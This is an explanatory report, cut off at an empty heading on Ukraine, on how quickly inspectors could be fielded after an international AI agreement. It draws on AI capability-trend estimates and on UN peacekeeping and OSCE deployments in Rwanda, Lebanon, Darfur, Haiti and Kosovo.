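# How quickly international inspectors could be in place after an AI agreement, and who would staff them

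## What has to happen between an agreement and the first inspection

International agreements that restrict dangerous technologies often rely on inspectors, who have a legal right to enter sites, examine equipment and records, and report whether the parties are complying. Inspectors are rarely in place when governments sign, because somebody still has to appoint, pay, train and equip them, and the states they will inspect have to let them in. Researchers have proposed similar inspections for advanced AI, which companies develop in data centres holding thousands of specialised processors called AI chips.

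How soon an inspector could first enter a data centre after governments sign an AI agreement depends largely on the order in which the necessary steps have to happen. No such agreement appears to be in force as of December 2026, so any estimate is an inference from earlier missions and published proposals.

### The steps and the longest chain

The parties, or a body such as the UN Security Council, must first create the mission and give the verification body (the organisation or national teams that check compliance) a legal right of entry. A new organisation then needs a budget, because it cannot sign employment contracts or purchase orders without authority to spend. After that, it needs a head who can decide its structure and approve appointments.

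Recruitment means writing job descriptions, interviewing candidates and waiting while they work out their notice elsewhere. Vetting follows, and at an AI site it would matter to both sides, since an inspector might come close to a company's most valuable trade secrets. Recruits then train in the agreement's procedures. The inspecting body also has to buy, test and ship equipment, and persuade the inspected state that the devices collect only what the agreement allows. In a step called inspector designation, that state receives a list of proposed inspectors and accepts or rejects each one. Visas can then be issued. The parties also submit site declarations, which for AI would probably list data centres, their chips and their uses. These steps must be finished before a baseline inspection can compare a declaration with what is at the site.

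Many of these steps can overlap. While the inspectorate is still hiring, governments can compile declarations, and a procurement office with money and a specification can order instruments. Other steps must happen in order. Inspectors must be identified by name before they can be designated, and a baseline inspection needs a declaration to check. The longest chain of dependent steps, which project planners call the critical path, therefore determines the earliest possible date for the first inspection.

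A simplified case with five steps makes this concrete. The durations are invented, and the agreement is assumed to bind the parties from signature.

| Step | Days needed | Can start after | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget approval | 30 | Signature | 30 |
| Recruitment and vetting | 90 | Budget approval | 120 |
| Training | 45 | Recruitment and vetting | 165 |
| Equipment | 100 | Budget approval | 130 |
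| Site declarations | 60 | Signature | 60 |

Done one after another, the five steps would take 325 days. With overlap, the first inspection can take place on day 165, when staffing is complete (30 days for funding, 90 for recruitment and 45 for the remaining staffing step). Equipment arrives on day 130, 100 days after funding, and declarations are ready on day 60, so faster declarations would not bring the inspection forward. If the body has a roster, a list of people selected in advance, recruitment takes 10 days instead of 90 and staffing is complete on day 85. The inspection must still wait for the equipment, so it moves forward by only 35 days, to day 130. If the money is also available beforehand, the equipment arrives on day 100 and the inspection can take place then.

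Because durations vary, several chains of tasks of similar length are more likely to cause a delay than one. If three independent chains each have an 80% chance of finishing by a target date, the chance that all three finish by then is about 51%.

For AI, the time needed to prepare equipment is the hardest to estimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking how a state uses large numbers of AI chips. Interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation. Security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that record a data centre's power use all need further research. Until that research has made substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get round them. Inspectors could therefore begin interviewing staff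 long before they had trustworthy instruments, but the interviews would settle less, because their value depends on whether people with something to hide can lie without detection.

### Signature, entry into force and provisional application

The worked case left out the wait between signing a treaty and its entry into force, the date on which it becomes legally binding. This wait can be longer than all the others. Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to carry it out. Most major treaties also need ratification, a government's formal consent to be bound, given after whatever approval its domestic law requires, often a vote in parliament. A treaty enters into force when the conditions written into it are met, typically a set number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force. Its preparatory organisation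 runs monitoring stations around the world, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

States can avoid waiting for a treaty to enter into force by applying it provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows this for all or part of a treaty, if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Governments could apply the articles on declarations and inspector access at once and leave the rest for ratification. The arrangement is fragile because, unless the states have agreed otherwise, any one of them can end it for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. It also doesn't provide money that a parliament has yet to approve.

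If ratification takes 300 days and no preparation can begin until then, the first inspection in the example slips from day 165 to day 465. If the parties apply the inspection articles provisionally, it stays at day 165. The parties could also recruit, train and buy equipment during ratification, then inspect a week after entry into force. That mission's fielding time would be 7 days counted from entry into force but 307 days counted from signature, so fielding times for different missions can be compared only when they are counted from the same starting point.

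### Four end points

The end of this period causes as much confusion as the start, because a government that announces that inspectors are "in place" may mean any of four things.

The first people to arrive are usually a small advance team that rents offices, meets officials and arranges transport. In the example, a few borrowed staff might land on day 20, but the first inspection doesn't happen until day 165. It shows that inspectors can get access to one site, quite possibly one that the host was willing to open.

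The third end point is the day on which inspectors have visited all declared sites once. The date depends on the number of sites and teams. With 60 declared data centres and four teams that each complete one site a week, the round takes 15 weeks and ends around day 270. A week may be optimistic if inspectors have to test the AI models they find. Running a single model through the tests behind *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, typically takes at least one to two weeks. At two weeks a site, the round would last until about day 375. The round covers only what the parties chose to declare, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate problem.

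The fourth end point, full authorised strength, is the day the mission has all the staff it is permitted to have. This may come after the baseline round, or never if posts stay vacant. It is a poor guide to when checking began, but it affects how long the mission can keep up the pace.

### Three kinds of inspector

The number of these steps a mission has to take depends on whom the inspectors work for. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish three models. States can inspect each other with their own officials, the agreement can create a new organisation with its own inspectors, or the parties can delegate the job to an existing organisation.

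The figures come from the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, states inspect each other 95% of the time. Inspectors from an institution account for 4.9% of the bilateral cases and 47.4% of the multilateral ones. These appear to be shares of mechanisms rather than treaties, since no whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer comes to 4.9%. The institutional figure combines new and existing organisations, so it doesn't show how often governments created a new one. The data also don't cover how long inspectors took to arrive.

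The effects on speed therefore have to be inferred. National teams can use officials whom their government already pays and has vetted, which removes many of the staffing steps, though each side must still accept the people the other nominates. An existing organisation needs a new mandate and may lack people who understand AI, but it already has a payroll, a legal identity and managers. A new organisation starts with none of these and appears to be the slowest of the three to set up. Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless recommend a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty, arguing that large numbers of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political.

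An agreement between two powers might look quite different. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from the same database on the intensity of their verification, using weights they chose themselves. START I, New START and the INF Treaty scored highest, and all three are nuclear arms agreements that were originally between Washington and Moscow. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same reasons and the same ability to demand strict checks.

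Some monitoring can start before any inspector arrives, though it is weaker than monitoring with inspectors. States watch each other with satellites and other intelligence methods, known in arms control as national technical means. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect states to keep doing some of the tracking of chips and electricity use themselves as well.

### What a wait costs when AI is improving

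A missile factory changes little if inspections are delayed by a year, but AI systems change faster. One measure of how much a delay matters is the growth in the length of task these systems can complete. METR tracks this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a given system has an even chance of completing. METR estimates it by giving the system tasks of known length and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can work unattended.

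*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and noted a possible acceleration since 2024. In January, METR (2026) estimated 131 days for the period since 2023. The latest update to METR's results is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days, and that the best systems complete tasks of about one human working week.

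If the doubling time is T days and stays constant, a wait of t days multiplies the time horizon by 2^(t/T).

| Doubling time | After 30 days | After 120 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 1.2 times | 1.9 times | 6.9 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.2 times | 2.1 times | 10 times |

AI systems would improve little during a 30-day wait at any of these rates. Over a year at the newest rate, they would go from doing tasks that take a person one working week to doing tasks that take about ten, if the trend held and nobody kept to limits in the meantime.

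These numbers are less certain than the table suggests. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval around METR's 12-hour estimate for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That thirteenfold range is wider than a year of growth in the table's fastest row. The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their human times as estimates. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Doublings also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems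 and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are mainly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data on real research work to calculate that systems reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the second figure after his own adjustment. He also argues that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Even so, OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents finished alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to TechRadar's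 *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The fastest row of the table is best read as a rate for well-specified technical tasks.

Some evidence suggests that AI progress could speed up during a wait. METR spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and estimated that its models' scores on a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An index score does not convert directly into task length. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

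The same investigation covered three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. METR's time-horizon page covers only public models, so an inspector entering a data centre could find systems more capable than any on that page. Inspection procedures also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so an inspectorate that needed a year to field its first team might have to rewrite parts of its training course before anyone had used it.

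## UN peacekeeping in Rwanda, Darfur and Haiti, and the 30-day and 90-day targets

UN peacekeeping offers one of the longest records of how quickly people arrive after an international decision to send them. Peacekeepers are soldiers, police officers and civilians who go to a country in or just out of a war to monitor a ceasefire, protect civilians or help a new government take over. The Security Council can create a mission with a single vote, but it has nobody of its own to send. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, member states were to provide forces to the Council through special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one. UN officials must therefore ask governments for units for each mission.

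Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021), in *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, describe how the UN recruits troops for a mission. UN officials sound out possible contributors while the Security Council is still considering the mission. A willing government gets whatever approval its own law requires and normally signs a memorandum with the UN covering equipment, logistics and payment. It then assembles and equips its troops, and either the government or the UN transports them. Governments can withdraw during this process. The troop number in a Council resolution is a maximum, and governments have not committed to supply that many.

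### Rwanda, 1993 and 1994

On 4 August 1993 the Rwandan government and the rebel Rwandese Patriotic Front signed a peace agreement at Arusha in Tanzania. They wanted a neutral international force to secure the capital, Kigali, trace hidden weapons and supervise the demobilisation of soldiers, and they assumed in their timetable that it could arrive in about a month. According to the UN's 1999 independent inquiry into the Rwandan genocide, UN officials had told them well before the signing that this was unrealistic.

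The government had also pressed the UN to start planning before the signing. The UN declined because it wanted the parties to show their commitment by signing first. So a reconnaissance team led by the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire did not visit until late August, and the Secretary-General sent his proposal to the Council on 24 September. The Council created the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR) on 5 October. Dallaire landed in Kigali on 22 October, and an advance team of 21 military personnel joined him on 27 October.

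The advance team arrived 22 days after the resolution, which is quick, but 84 days after the agreement. The mission did not legally exist for the first 62 of those days. In mid-September, a joint delegation of the two Rwandan parties had warned the Secretary-General that delay might wreck the peace process. He replied that even if the Council approved the force they wanted, it would take at least two to three months to deploy, and Rwandans would have to rely on themselves until then.

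The reconnaissance team thought the mission needed 4,500 troops, but UN officials proposed 2,548 because they did not expect the Council to accept more. They were probably right, since the United States had suggested a symbolic presence of 100.

UNAMIR had about 2,500 troops, nearly its authorised strength, when the genocide began in April 1994, six months after the resolution. Despite these numbers, it was not ready to act. The mission had asked for 22 armoured personnel carriers and received eight, of which five were roadworthy. The Bangladeshi contingent had arrived without the most basic supplies. On 8 April the mission's leaders told headquarters that most units had drinking water for one or two days. The United Nations inquiry concluded that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres, and it blamed the failure on a lack of resources and political will.

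Reinforcing the mission went worse. After ten Belgian peacekeepers were murdered, Belgium withdrew its contingent, and on 21 April the Council cut UNAMIR to a minimal force. The Secretary-General asked the Council to reconsider on 29 April, but it did not authorise an expanded mission, UNAMIR II, with 5,500 troops, until 17 May. On 19 June, 33 days later, the mission still had only 503 people, and the Secretary-General expected the first reinforcements in the first week of July at the earliest. By 18 July the Rwandese Patriotic Front controlled the whole country outside a zone held by French-led troops. The genocide ended around then, after about 100 days and 800,000 deaths.

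Those French-led troops had arrived much faster. France formally offered to lead a separate operation on 20 June, the Council authorised it on 22 June, and French soldiers began crossing the border the next day. France could start alone because it had its own troops, aircraft and chain of command. It had also been an ally of the Rwandan government, which made its neutrality doubtful. Dallaire warned headquarters about the consequences for his peacekeepers from the same countries as the French-led contingents. A government with its own people and transport can deploy in days, but the other side has to be willing to trust it.

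### The 2000 targets and what they count from

Until 2000 the UN had no agreed standard for how fast a mission should deploy. The *Report of the Panel on United Nations Peace Operations* (2000), usually called the Brahimi report after the panel's chair, Lakhdar Brahimi, proposed one. It said the UN should be able to deploy a traditional mission fully within 30 days and a complex mission within 90, with the headquarters of a complex mission working within 15. According to a UN press release from the time, traditional missions monitor ceasefires and the separation of armies after wars between states, and complex missions help to end conflicts within a state.

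The 30-day and 90-day periods both start when the Security Council adopts its resolution. The panel wanted fast deployment, however, because the first six to twelve weeks after a ceasefire or peace accord are often the most critical for a stable peace and for the peacekeepers' credibility. The resolution can come long after the accord. In Rwanda the Council acted almost nine weeks after the Arusha agreement was signed, so a force that took the full 90 days would have been complete nearly 22 weeks after the signing. UNAMIR II could have reached full strength as late as 15 August 1994, four weeks after the genocide ended, and still have met the target.

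The targets are also strict because they require the whole mission to be in place and properly equipped, while a government might settle for announcing an advance team. The panel said the UN could not meet them under the conditions of 2000. Many member states opposed a standing army or police force, resisted firm standby commitments, and discouraged UN staff from planning a mission without specific authority. The Secretary-General could buy and hire very little before a resolution.

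Buying equipment could by itself take longer than the 90-day deadline, which is just under 13 weeks. A purchase went through roughly eight steps, from writing the requisition to delivery, and could take 17 to 21 weeks for generators and communications equipment, 20 weeks for office furniture and 27 weeks for heavy vehicles. Contracts agreed in advance with suppliers helped, but a light vehicle still took 14 weeks to produce and four more to deliver.

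### Lebanon in 2006

The expansion of the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) is the usual example of a fast deployment. UNIFIL had been in southern Lebanon since 1978 and had about 2,000 troops when Israel and the armed group Hezbollah went to war in July 2006. On 11 August the Security Council raised the force's maximum size to 15,000 troops. The first French reinforcements landed about a week later, Italian troops followed by sea in early September, and the force had more than 10,000 troops by the end of the year.

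Lundgren and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study of the operation, attribute part of this speed to European governments that used their own transport rather than waiting for the UN to arrange it. UNIFIL also had the advantage of an existing headquarters, a legal status in Lebanon and people who knew the area. Lebanon wanted the troops, and Israel had reason to want them because the resolution linked its withdrawal to their deployment.

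UNIFIL's early deployment was faster than its later build-up. At the end of the year, more than four months after the resolution, it was still thousands of troops below its ceiling, though commanders don't necessarily need that many. Lundgren and colleagues rank UNIFIL only around the middle of 28 missions, two places behind UNAMIR. Their entry presumably refers to the 2006 expansion, because their data start in 1991. They also found that contributors with larger defence budgets deployed faster only in a mission's early months, which fits what happened in Lebanon.

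### Darfur in 2007 and 2008

In Resolution 1769 of 31 July 2007, the Council created UNAMID, a joint mission of the UN and the African Union for Darfur, in western Sudan. It authorised 19,555 military personnel and more than 6,000 police, about 26,000 people in all. UNAMID took over from an African Union force on 31 December 2007 with about 9,000 people. A year later it had about 15,000, less than 60% of what the Council had authorised 17 months before.

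Most of the 9,000 were already in Darfur with the African Union and changed to UN berets, so the UN had brought in even fewer people than that figure suggests. Lundgren and colleagues leave these transferred troops out of their data because moving them is an administrative decision. With those troops excluded, UNAMID appears to be the third slowest of the 28 missions.

Sudan's government caused part of the delay. It had insisted on a mainly African force, and it used this condition to reject particular contributors. Sweden and Norway withdrew a joint engineering unit in January 2008 after Sudan refused to accept it. Sudan was also slow to provide land, visas and customs clearance, and it signed the agreement on the mission's legal status only in February 2008, after the mission had started work.

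Other delays had little to do with the Sudanese government. The mission's planners wanted 24 military helicopters, 18 for transport and six armed, to cover a region with few roads. Governments that owned suitable helicopters did not provide them, despite repeated appeals in 2008. Several African battalions lacked the equipment that UN standards required. Supplies had to cross most of Sudan from the Red Sea coast, and Lundgren and colleagues find that deployments to large countries are generally slower.

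Nobody can say how many of the missing troops each cause accounts for, because the causes reinforced each other. Engineers build the camps where later battalions live, so by refusing one engineering unit Sudan could delay infantry it had already accepted. Neither cause alone explains the shortfall. The mission would still have had no military helicopters if Sudan had let everybody in at once. Sudan could also have turned away some of what the mission needed even if governments had offered everything on the list.

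### Haiti since 2022

Haiti's government asked for an international armed force in October 2022, as gangs took over much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. The main difficulty was finding a country to lead it. Kenya volunteered in July 2023, and the Council authorised a Kenya-led mission on 2 October 2023. The mission was not a UN peacekeeping operation and depended mostly on voluntary contributions.

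In January 2024 Kenya's High Court blocked the deployment, partly because Kenya had no reciprocal policing agreement with Haiti. The two governments signed one on 1 March. By then gangs were attacking the airport in Port-au-Prince, which closed for more than two months. Haiti's prime minister was stranded abroad and announced his resignation from there. The first Kenyan police landed on 25 June 2024, 267 days after the authorisation and about 20 months after the request.

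The mission was 15 months old when the Council decided to replace it, according to Radio Generation's *Gang Suppression Force news*. It stayed at about 1,000 personnel instead of the planned 2,500 and was short of money throughout, according to Associated Press' *Haiti’s new UN-backed gang-fighting force exceeds funding expectations* (2026).

On 30 September 2025 the Council approved a larger successor, the Gang Suppression Force, with 5,500 soldiers and police. The following February the force announced that it was already operational in Haiti. Only days earlier its head, Jack Christofides, had said that the first contingents would arrive in April and the full force by October, according to Diario Libre's *Fuerza contra pandillas afirma que ya opera en Haití para apoyar seguridad* (2026). The announcement presumably referred to people remaining from the Kenya-led mission. The first new foreign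 troops, a team from Chad, arrived on schedule in April, according to Associated Press' *First foreign troop in new gang suppression force lands in Haiti* (2026), about six months after the resolution.

By then, governments had pledged more than the 5,500 people needed, Associated Press reported, and the UN envoy expected all of them in Haiti between the autumn and the end of the year. They had also pledged more than $200 million, of which only $59 million had been paid out. But the force had just over 1,000 people shortly before its first mandate ran out on 30 September 2026, according to Radio Generation's *Chadian troops arrive in Haiti to boost force fighting gangs*. That was less than a fifth of its authorised strength, and about as many as the Kenya-led mission had reached.

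A spokesperson blamed "logistical constraints", according to Scripps News' *UN puts new focus on containing Haiti's gang violence*. Contributors struggled to get their equipment to Haiti, and some had to be flown in at great expense. The force was still operating in late November, when the UN gave Haiti's government ten armoured vehicles for it, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026). The vehicles arrived 419 days after the resolution.

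The table counts all six deployments from the resolution that authorised them.

| Deployment | Resolution | Authorised or planned strength | First arrivals | Later strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, first force | 5 October 1993 | 2,548 troops | Advance team of 21 after 22 days | About 2,500 after 6 months |
| Rwanda, reinforced force | 17 May 1994 | 5,500 troops | Expected after 45 days at the earliest | 503 after 33 days |
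| Lebanon, expanded force | 11 August 2006 | 15,000 troops | After about a week | More than 10,000 after nearly 5 months |
| Darfur | 31 July 2007 | About 26,000 troops and police | About 9,000 at handover after 5 months, most already there | About 15,000 after 17 months |
| Haiti, Kenya-led mission | 2 October 2023 | 2,500 | After 267 days | About 1,000 after 2 years |
| Haiti, successor force | 30 September 2025 | 5,500 | After about 6 months | Just over 1,000 after nearly a year |

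### How often missions met the targets

These cases may not be typical, because they are well known partly for having gone badly or well. Lundgren and colleagues assembled the first systematic data, on 28 UN missions between 1991 and 2015 that each had at least 1,000 troops. They divided every country's contribution into units of 100 soldiers and recorded how many months each unit took to arrive after the Council created the mission. Egypt's contingent in one Sudan mission built up slowly. It had nine soldiers there after three months, 98 after five and 173 in the sixth month, then sent another 459 in the seventh.

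The median deployment time, by which half of the units that eventually came had arrived, ranged from one month for a mission in Somalia to more than a year for one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Lundgren and colleagues do not count how many missions met the 30-day or 90-day target, but their results suggest that few complex missions did. A mission fully deployed within 90 days must have a median below three months, but they put the typical median at four months for countries that do not need parliamentary approval and six months for those that do.

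The real record is probably somewhat worse than these medians, which leave out the few units that took more than three years to arrive. They also leave out units that never arrived, because governments' pledges are confidential. The monthly figures are too coarse to test the 30-day target properly, since they don't distinguish a unit that arrived on day 29 from one that arrived a few days later.

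Missions created in the 2000s and 2010s deployed more slowly than those of the 1990s, even after adjustment for the size of the country, the severity of the conflict and the characteristics of the contributors. The Brahimi targets and related reforms evidently did not make deployment fast, though they may still have helped, since later missions might have been even slower without them. According to the United Nations, governments now pledge some units at a higher level of readiness, to be deployed within 60 days of a request. A unit that meets this deadline could still take 60 of the 90 days allowed by the target, or more if the request comes after the resolution.

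The reasons some governments deployed faster than others are more useful for designing an inspectorate. Lundgren and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the monthly chance that a unit still at home would deploy. Needing parliamentary approval lowered that chance by about 26%. Norway, whose government can send troops abroad on its own authority, took four months on average. Sweden is similar in most other ways but often needs a vote in parliament, and it took over a year. Hosting refugees from the country at war raised the chance by 65%, perhaps because governments wanted to stop more from coming. Large contingents also arrived sooner.

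Money also seems to have affected how quickly countries deployed. The UN pays contributors the same amount for every soldier, $1,428 a month when Lundgren and colleagues wrote. That is worth more to governments that spend little on their armies, and those governments deployed faster. The researchers are somewhat cautious about this result because it varied with how they measured the incentive. Neither past peacekeeping experience nor distance made a clear difference.

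### How far this applies to AI inspectors

An AI inspectorate would probably need hundreds of specialists, while peacekeeping missions need thousands of soldiers. It would avoid most of the problems that delayed the forces in Darfur and Haiti. Inspectors can take commercial flights and stay in hotels, and data centres are rarely in war zones. Inspectors don't need helicopters, camps or armoured vehicles, though they do need instruments that may be hard to develop. Troop deployment times probably overstate how long a small inspectorate would take to deploy.

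But UN missions also had trouble finding civilian specialists, who are a closer comparison to AI inspectors than soldiers are. The United Nations panel found in 2000 that, in missions already six months to a year old, about half of the substantive civilian posts in the field and up to 40% of the posts in administration and logistics were vacant. A quarter of the 8,641 police positions in UN operations were also vacant. Missions had trouble filling civilian posts even though they needed far fewer civilians than soldiers.

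Recruitment was difficult partly because the skills were unusual. When the UN took over the government of Kosovo and East Timor in 1999, it needed people who could run a town or a ministry, and few of its staff could. Member states had not worked out in advance whom they might send, and the missions took time to specify whom they needed. Some governments eventually offered candidates, a few at no cost, but the UN did not accept them all, partly to avoid having too many staff from a few countries. An AI inspectorate could easily face the same problem, because people who understand large AI training runs are concentrated in a few countries and companies. An inspectorate that wants a wide mix of nationalities would have to turn some of them down or train others.

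An inspectorate would also need employers to release their staff. The UN panel found that department heads often discouraged or blocked their best staff from going into the field because they feared they could not replace them. Staff had seen colleagues miss promotions while away, and outside recruits got contracts of six months to a year with no assurance of another job. AI companies would have a stronger reason to keep their engineers, and engineers who left might give up high salaries and company shares. The UN's flat payments appear to have attracted governments for which the money was worth a lot. Such payments would do little to attract AI specialists unless they were close to what the specialists already earn.

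Governments would rarely need a parliamentary vote to send a few civilian inspectors. But the Kenyan court case shows that a legal gap can stop a mission even after the Council has approved it. The two governments later closed that gap with a single agreement. Secrecy laws or export controls might create similar gaps for AI inspections, and governments could look for them before signing an agreement.

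The inspected state also has to let the inspectors in, and Sudan's example suggests how a reluctant state might delay them. Sudan accepted the mission in principle, then objected to particular contributors and was slow to process paperwork. A state hosting data centres could use inspector designation and visas in the same way. The likely hosts include the United States and China, which would be much harder to pressure than Sudan. Unlike Sudan, however, each side in an agreement between two powers would be sending inspectors as well as receiving them, so a government that held up the other side's team could expect the same treatment.

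Haiti waited 267 days for its first Kenyan police. If AI systems kept improving at the most recent rate mentioned earlier, the tasks they can complete would become about 5.4 times as long in that time.

The most encouraging precedent is UNAMIR's small advance team, which reached Kigali 22 days after the Council's vote. Its commander already knew the region because he had led the reconnaissance visit and a UN observer mission on the border between Uganda and Rwanda. An AI inspectorate might deploy about as quickly if it chose its head before the agreement was signed, borrowed a couple of dozen government specialists, and received visas promptly from the host country. Such a team could open an office and interview staff at a few data centres, but it could not inspect dozens of sites. UNAMIR took about six months to grow from its advance team to nearly full strength, and even then it lacked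 much of its equipment.

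## Civilian monitors in Kosovo in 1998 and Ukraine in 2014

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States, Russia and nearly all European states, has twice sent large numbers of unarmed civilian monitors into a conflict at short notice. In Kosovo in 1998 it planned for up to 2,000 people and had about 1,300 when it withdrew almost five months later. In Ukraine in 2014 it had a team at work within a day and reached its first target of 100 monitors in 32 days.

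Both missions depended on secondment, in which a government lends its citizens to an international organisation and usually keeps paying them. Governments nominate candidates, and the OSCE chooses among them. As in UN peacekeeping, a state that votes for a mission decides separately whether to send anyone.

### Kosovo

In 1998 Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. Yugoslav forces were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian guerrilla movement that wanted independence. On 13 October, under threat of NATO air strikes, the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, accepted a deal that the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke had negotiated. Yugoslavia would reduce its forces in the province, and the OSCE would send up to 2,000 "verifiers", with complete freedom of movement, to check that it did.

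The OSCE had a delegation of 13 in Belgrade by 17 October, the day NATO began watching Kosovo from the air. The OSCE formally created the Kosovo Verification Mission on 25 October, and the day counts in the table start from that date. All the figures except the one for January come from Loquai's *Kosovo*, which takes a mainly OSCE perspective and is critical of NATO.

| Date | Days after the decision | OSCE staff present |
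|---|---|---|
| 16 November 1998 | 22 | 60, in the headquarters and training centre |
| Mid-December 1998 | About 52 | 803, of whom almost half were local employees |
| 29 January 1999 | 96 | 1,020 international staff |
| 16 February 1999 | 114 | 934 international staff |
| 18 March 1999 | 144 | About 1,300, or 65% of the maximum |

The January figure comes from the OSCE (1999) and is hard to reconcile with the lower one for February. Either the mission lost people in between or the two counts covered different groups. The early numbers are even less clear. A British minister told Parliament that the OSCE's chair had reported 500 verifiers in place on 3 December, and that about 250 more a week would bring the total to 2,000 by mid-January (Hansard, 1998). But Loquai's figures for mid-December imply only a little over 400 international staff, and he says about a third of them were verifiers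 in the field, or roughly 140 people. The chair may have been counting observers from other missions.

The mission carried out its first weapons inspection on 11 December, 47 days after the decision, at a Yugoslav army barracks in Prizren.

Loquai blames the shortfall mainly on governments that supported the mission in words but were slow to send people and equipment. On 2 December the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, publicly criticised the mission's slow progress, especially on policing. His own government had decided only a week earlier to send 40 police officers. The head of mission, the American diplomat William Walker, added to the delay. He reached Kosovo three weeks after his appointment and made all staffing decisions himself, so experienced candidates sometimes waited weeks for an answer. The OSCE's small secretariat in Vienna had also never run anything so large. Most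 of its missions had no more than 25 members, and the biggest had about 400.

Equipment also arrived late. Governments worried about the safety of the people they sent, because Kosovo had mines and armed groups. The mission received its first armoured vehicle at the end of November and had about 40 a month later, one for every seven verifiers. The first medical team arrived on 7 December. Switzerland provided a rescue helicopter, but Yugoslavia refused to let it in. Training probably delayed the mission much less, because the course for new arrivals lasted only four days.

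Until the verifiers arrived, diplomatic observer missions monitored Kosovo. Several governments had set them up in the summer, and Yugoslavia agreed that they could expand and work on the OSCE's behalf. In mid-November they had nearly 300 members, about 60% of them American, and one armoured vehicle for every three people. They patrolled, mediated in local disputes and made civilians feel safer, and Loquai describes their relations with both sides as generally good. But there were too few of them to stay permanently even at the most dangerous places. In mid-November Serbian officials complained that no OSCE verifiers had arrived, while the guerrillas were moving back into areas that Yugoslav forces had left.

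Loquai believes the best chance of peace was between mid-October and early December, when Yugoslavia was mostly complying, and that a fast deployment across the province could have helped secure peace. This is plausible but impossible to test. The Kosovo Albanians had no part in negotiating the deal, and the guerrillas hoped to draw NATO into the war. More unarmed verifiers could have recorded the guerrillas' attacks sooner but could not have stopped them. Loquai also thinks somebody would have had to make the Albanian side comply. The OSCE withdrew its verifiers on 20 March 1999, and NATO began bombing four days later.

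### The REACT roster

In November 1999 the OSCE states agreed at a summit in Istanbul to create Rapid Expert Assistance and Co-operation Teams, or REACT. REACT was more a common way of finding people than a set of teams. The OSCE classified its posts by field of work, such as human rights or policing, and by seniority. Governments were to use the same categories when they recruited and trained candidates, so that they could quickly nominate somebody suitable when a post came up.

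REACT dealt with part of what had gone wrong in Kosovo, because a government that already knew what the OSCE expected of a police adviser could find one sooner. But it did not oblige governments to nominate anyone or employers to release the nominees, and it did not cover armoured cars.

REACT's effect on the OSCE's next big deployment, in Ukraine, is hard to find. Neukirch (2015), in *The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*, explains the mission's fast start without mentioning REACT. He credits a different list, which the secretariat had built in 2012 and 2013 and which covered only people already working for the OSCE. REACT may still have helped governments to supply the monitors who came afterwards. The OSCE's *A Peaceful Presence*, a study of the mission's first five years, recommended that the organisation develop its own roster of experts and get better access to its member states'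 rosters, which suggests that REACT had not fully met the need.

### Ukraine

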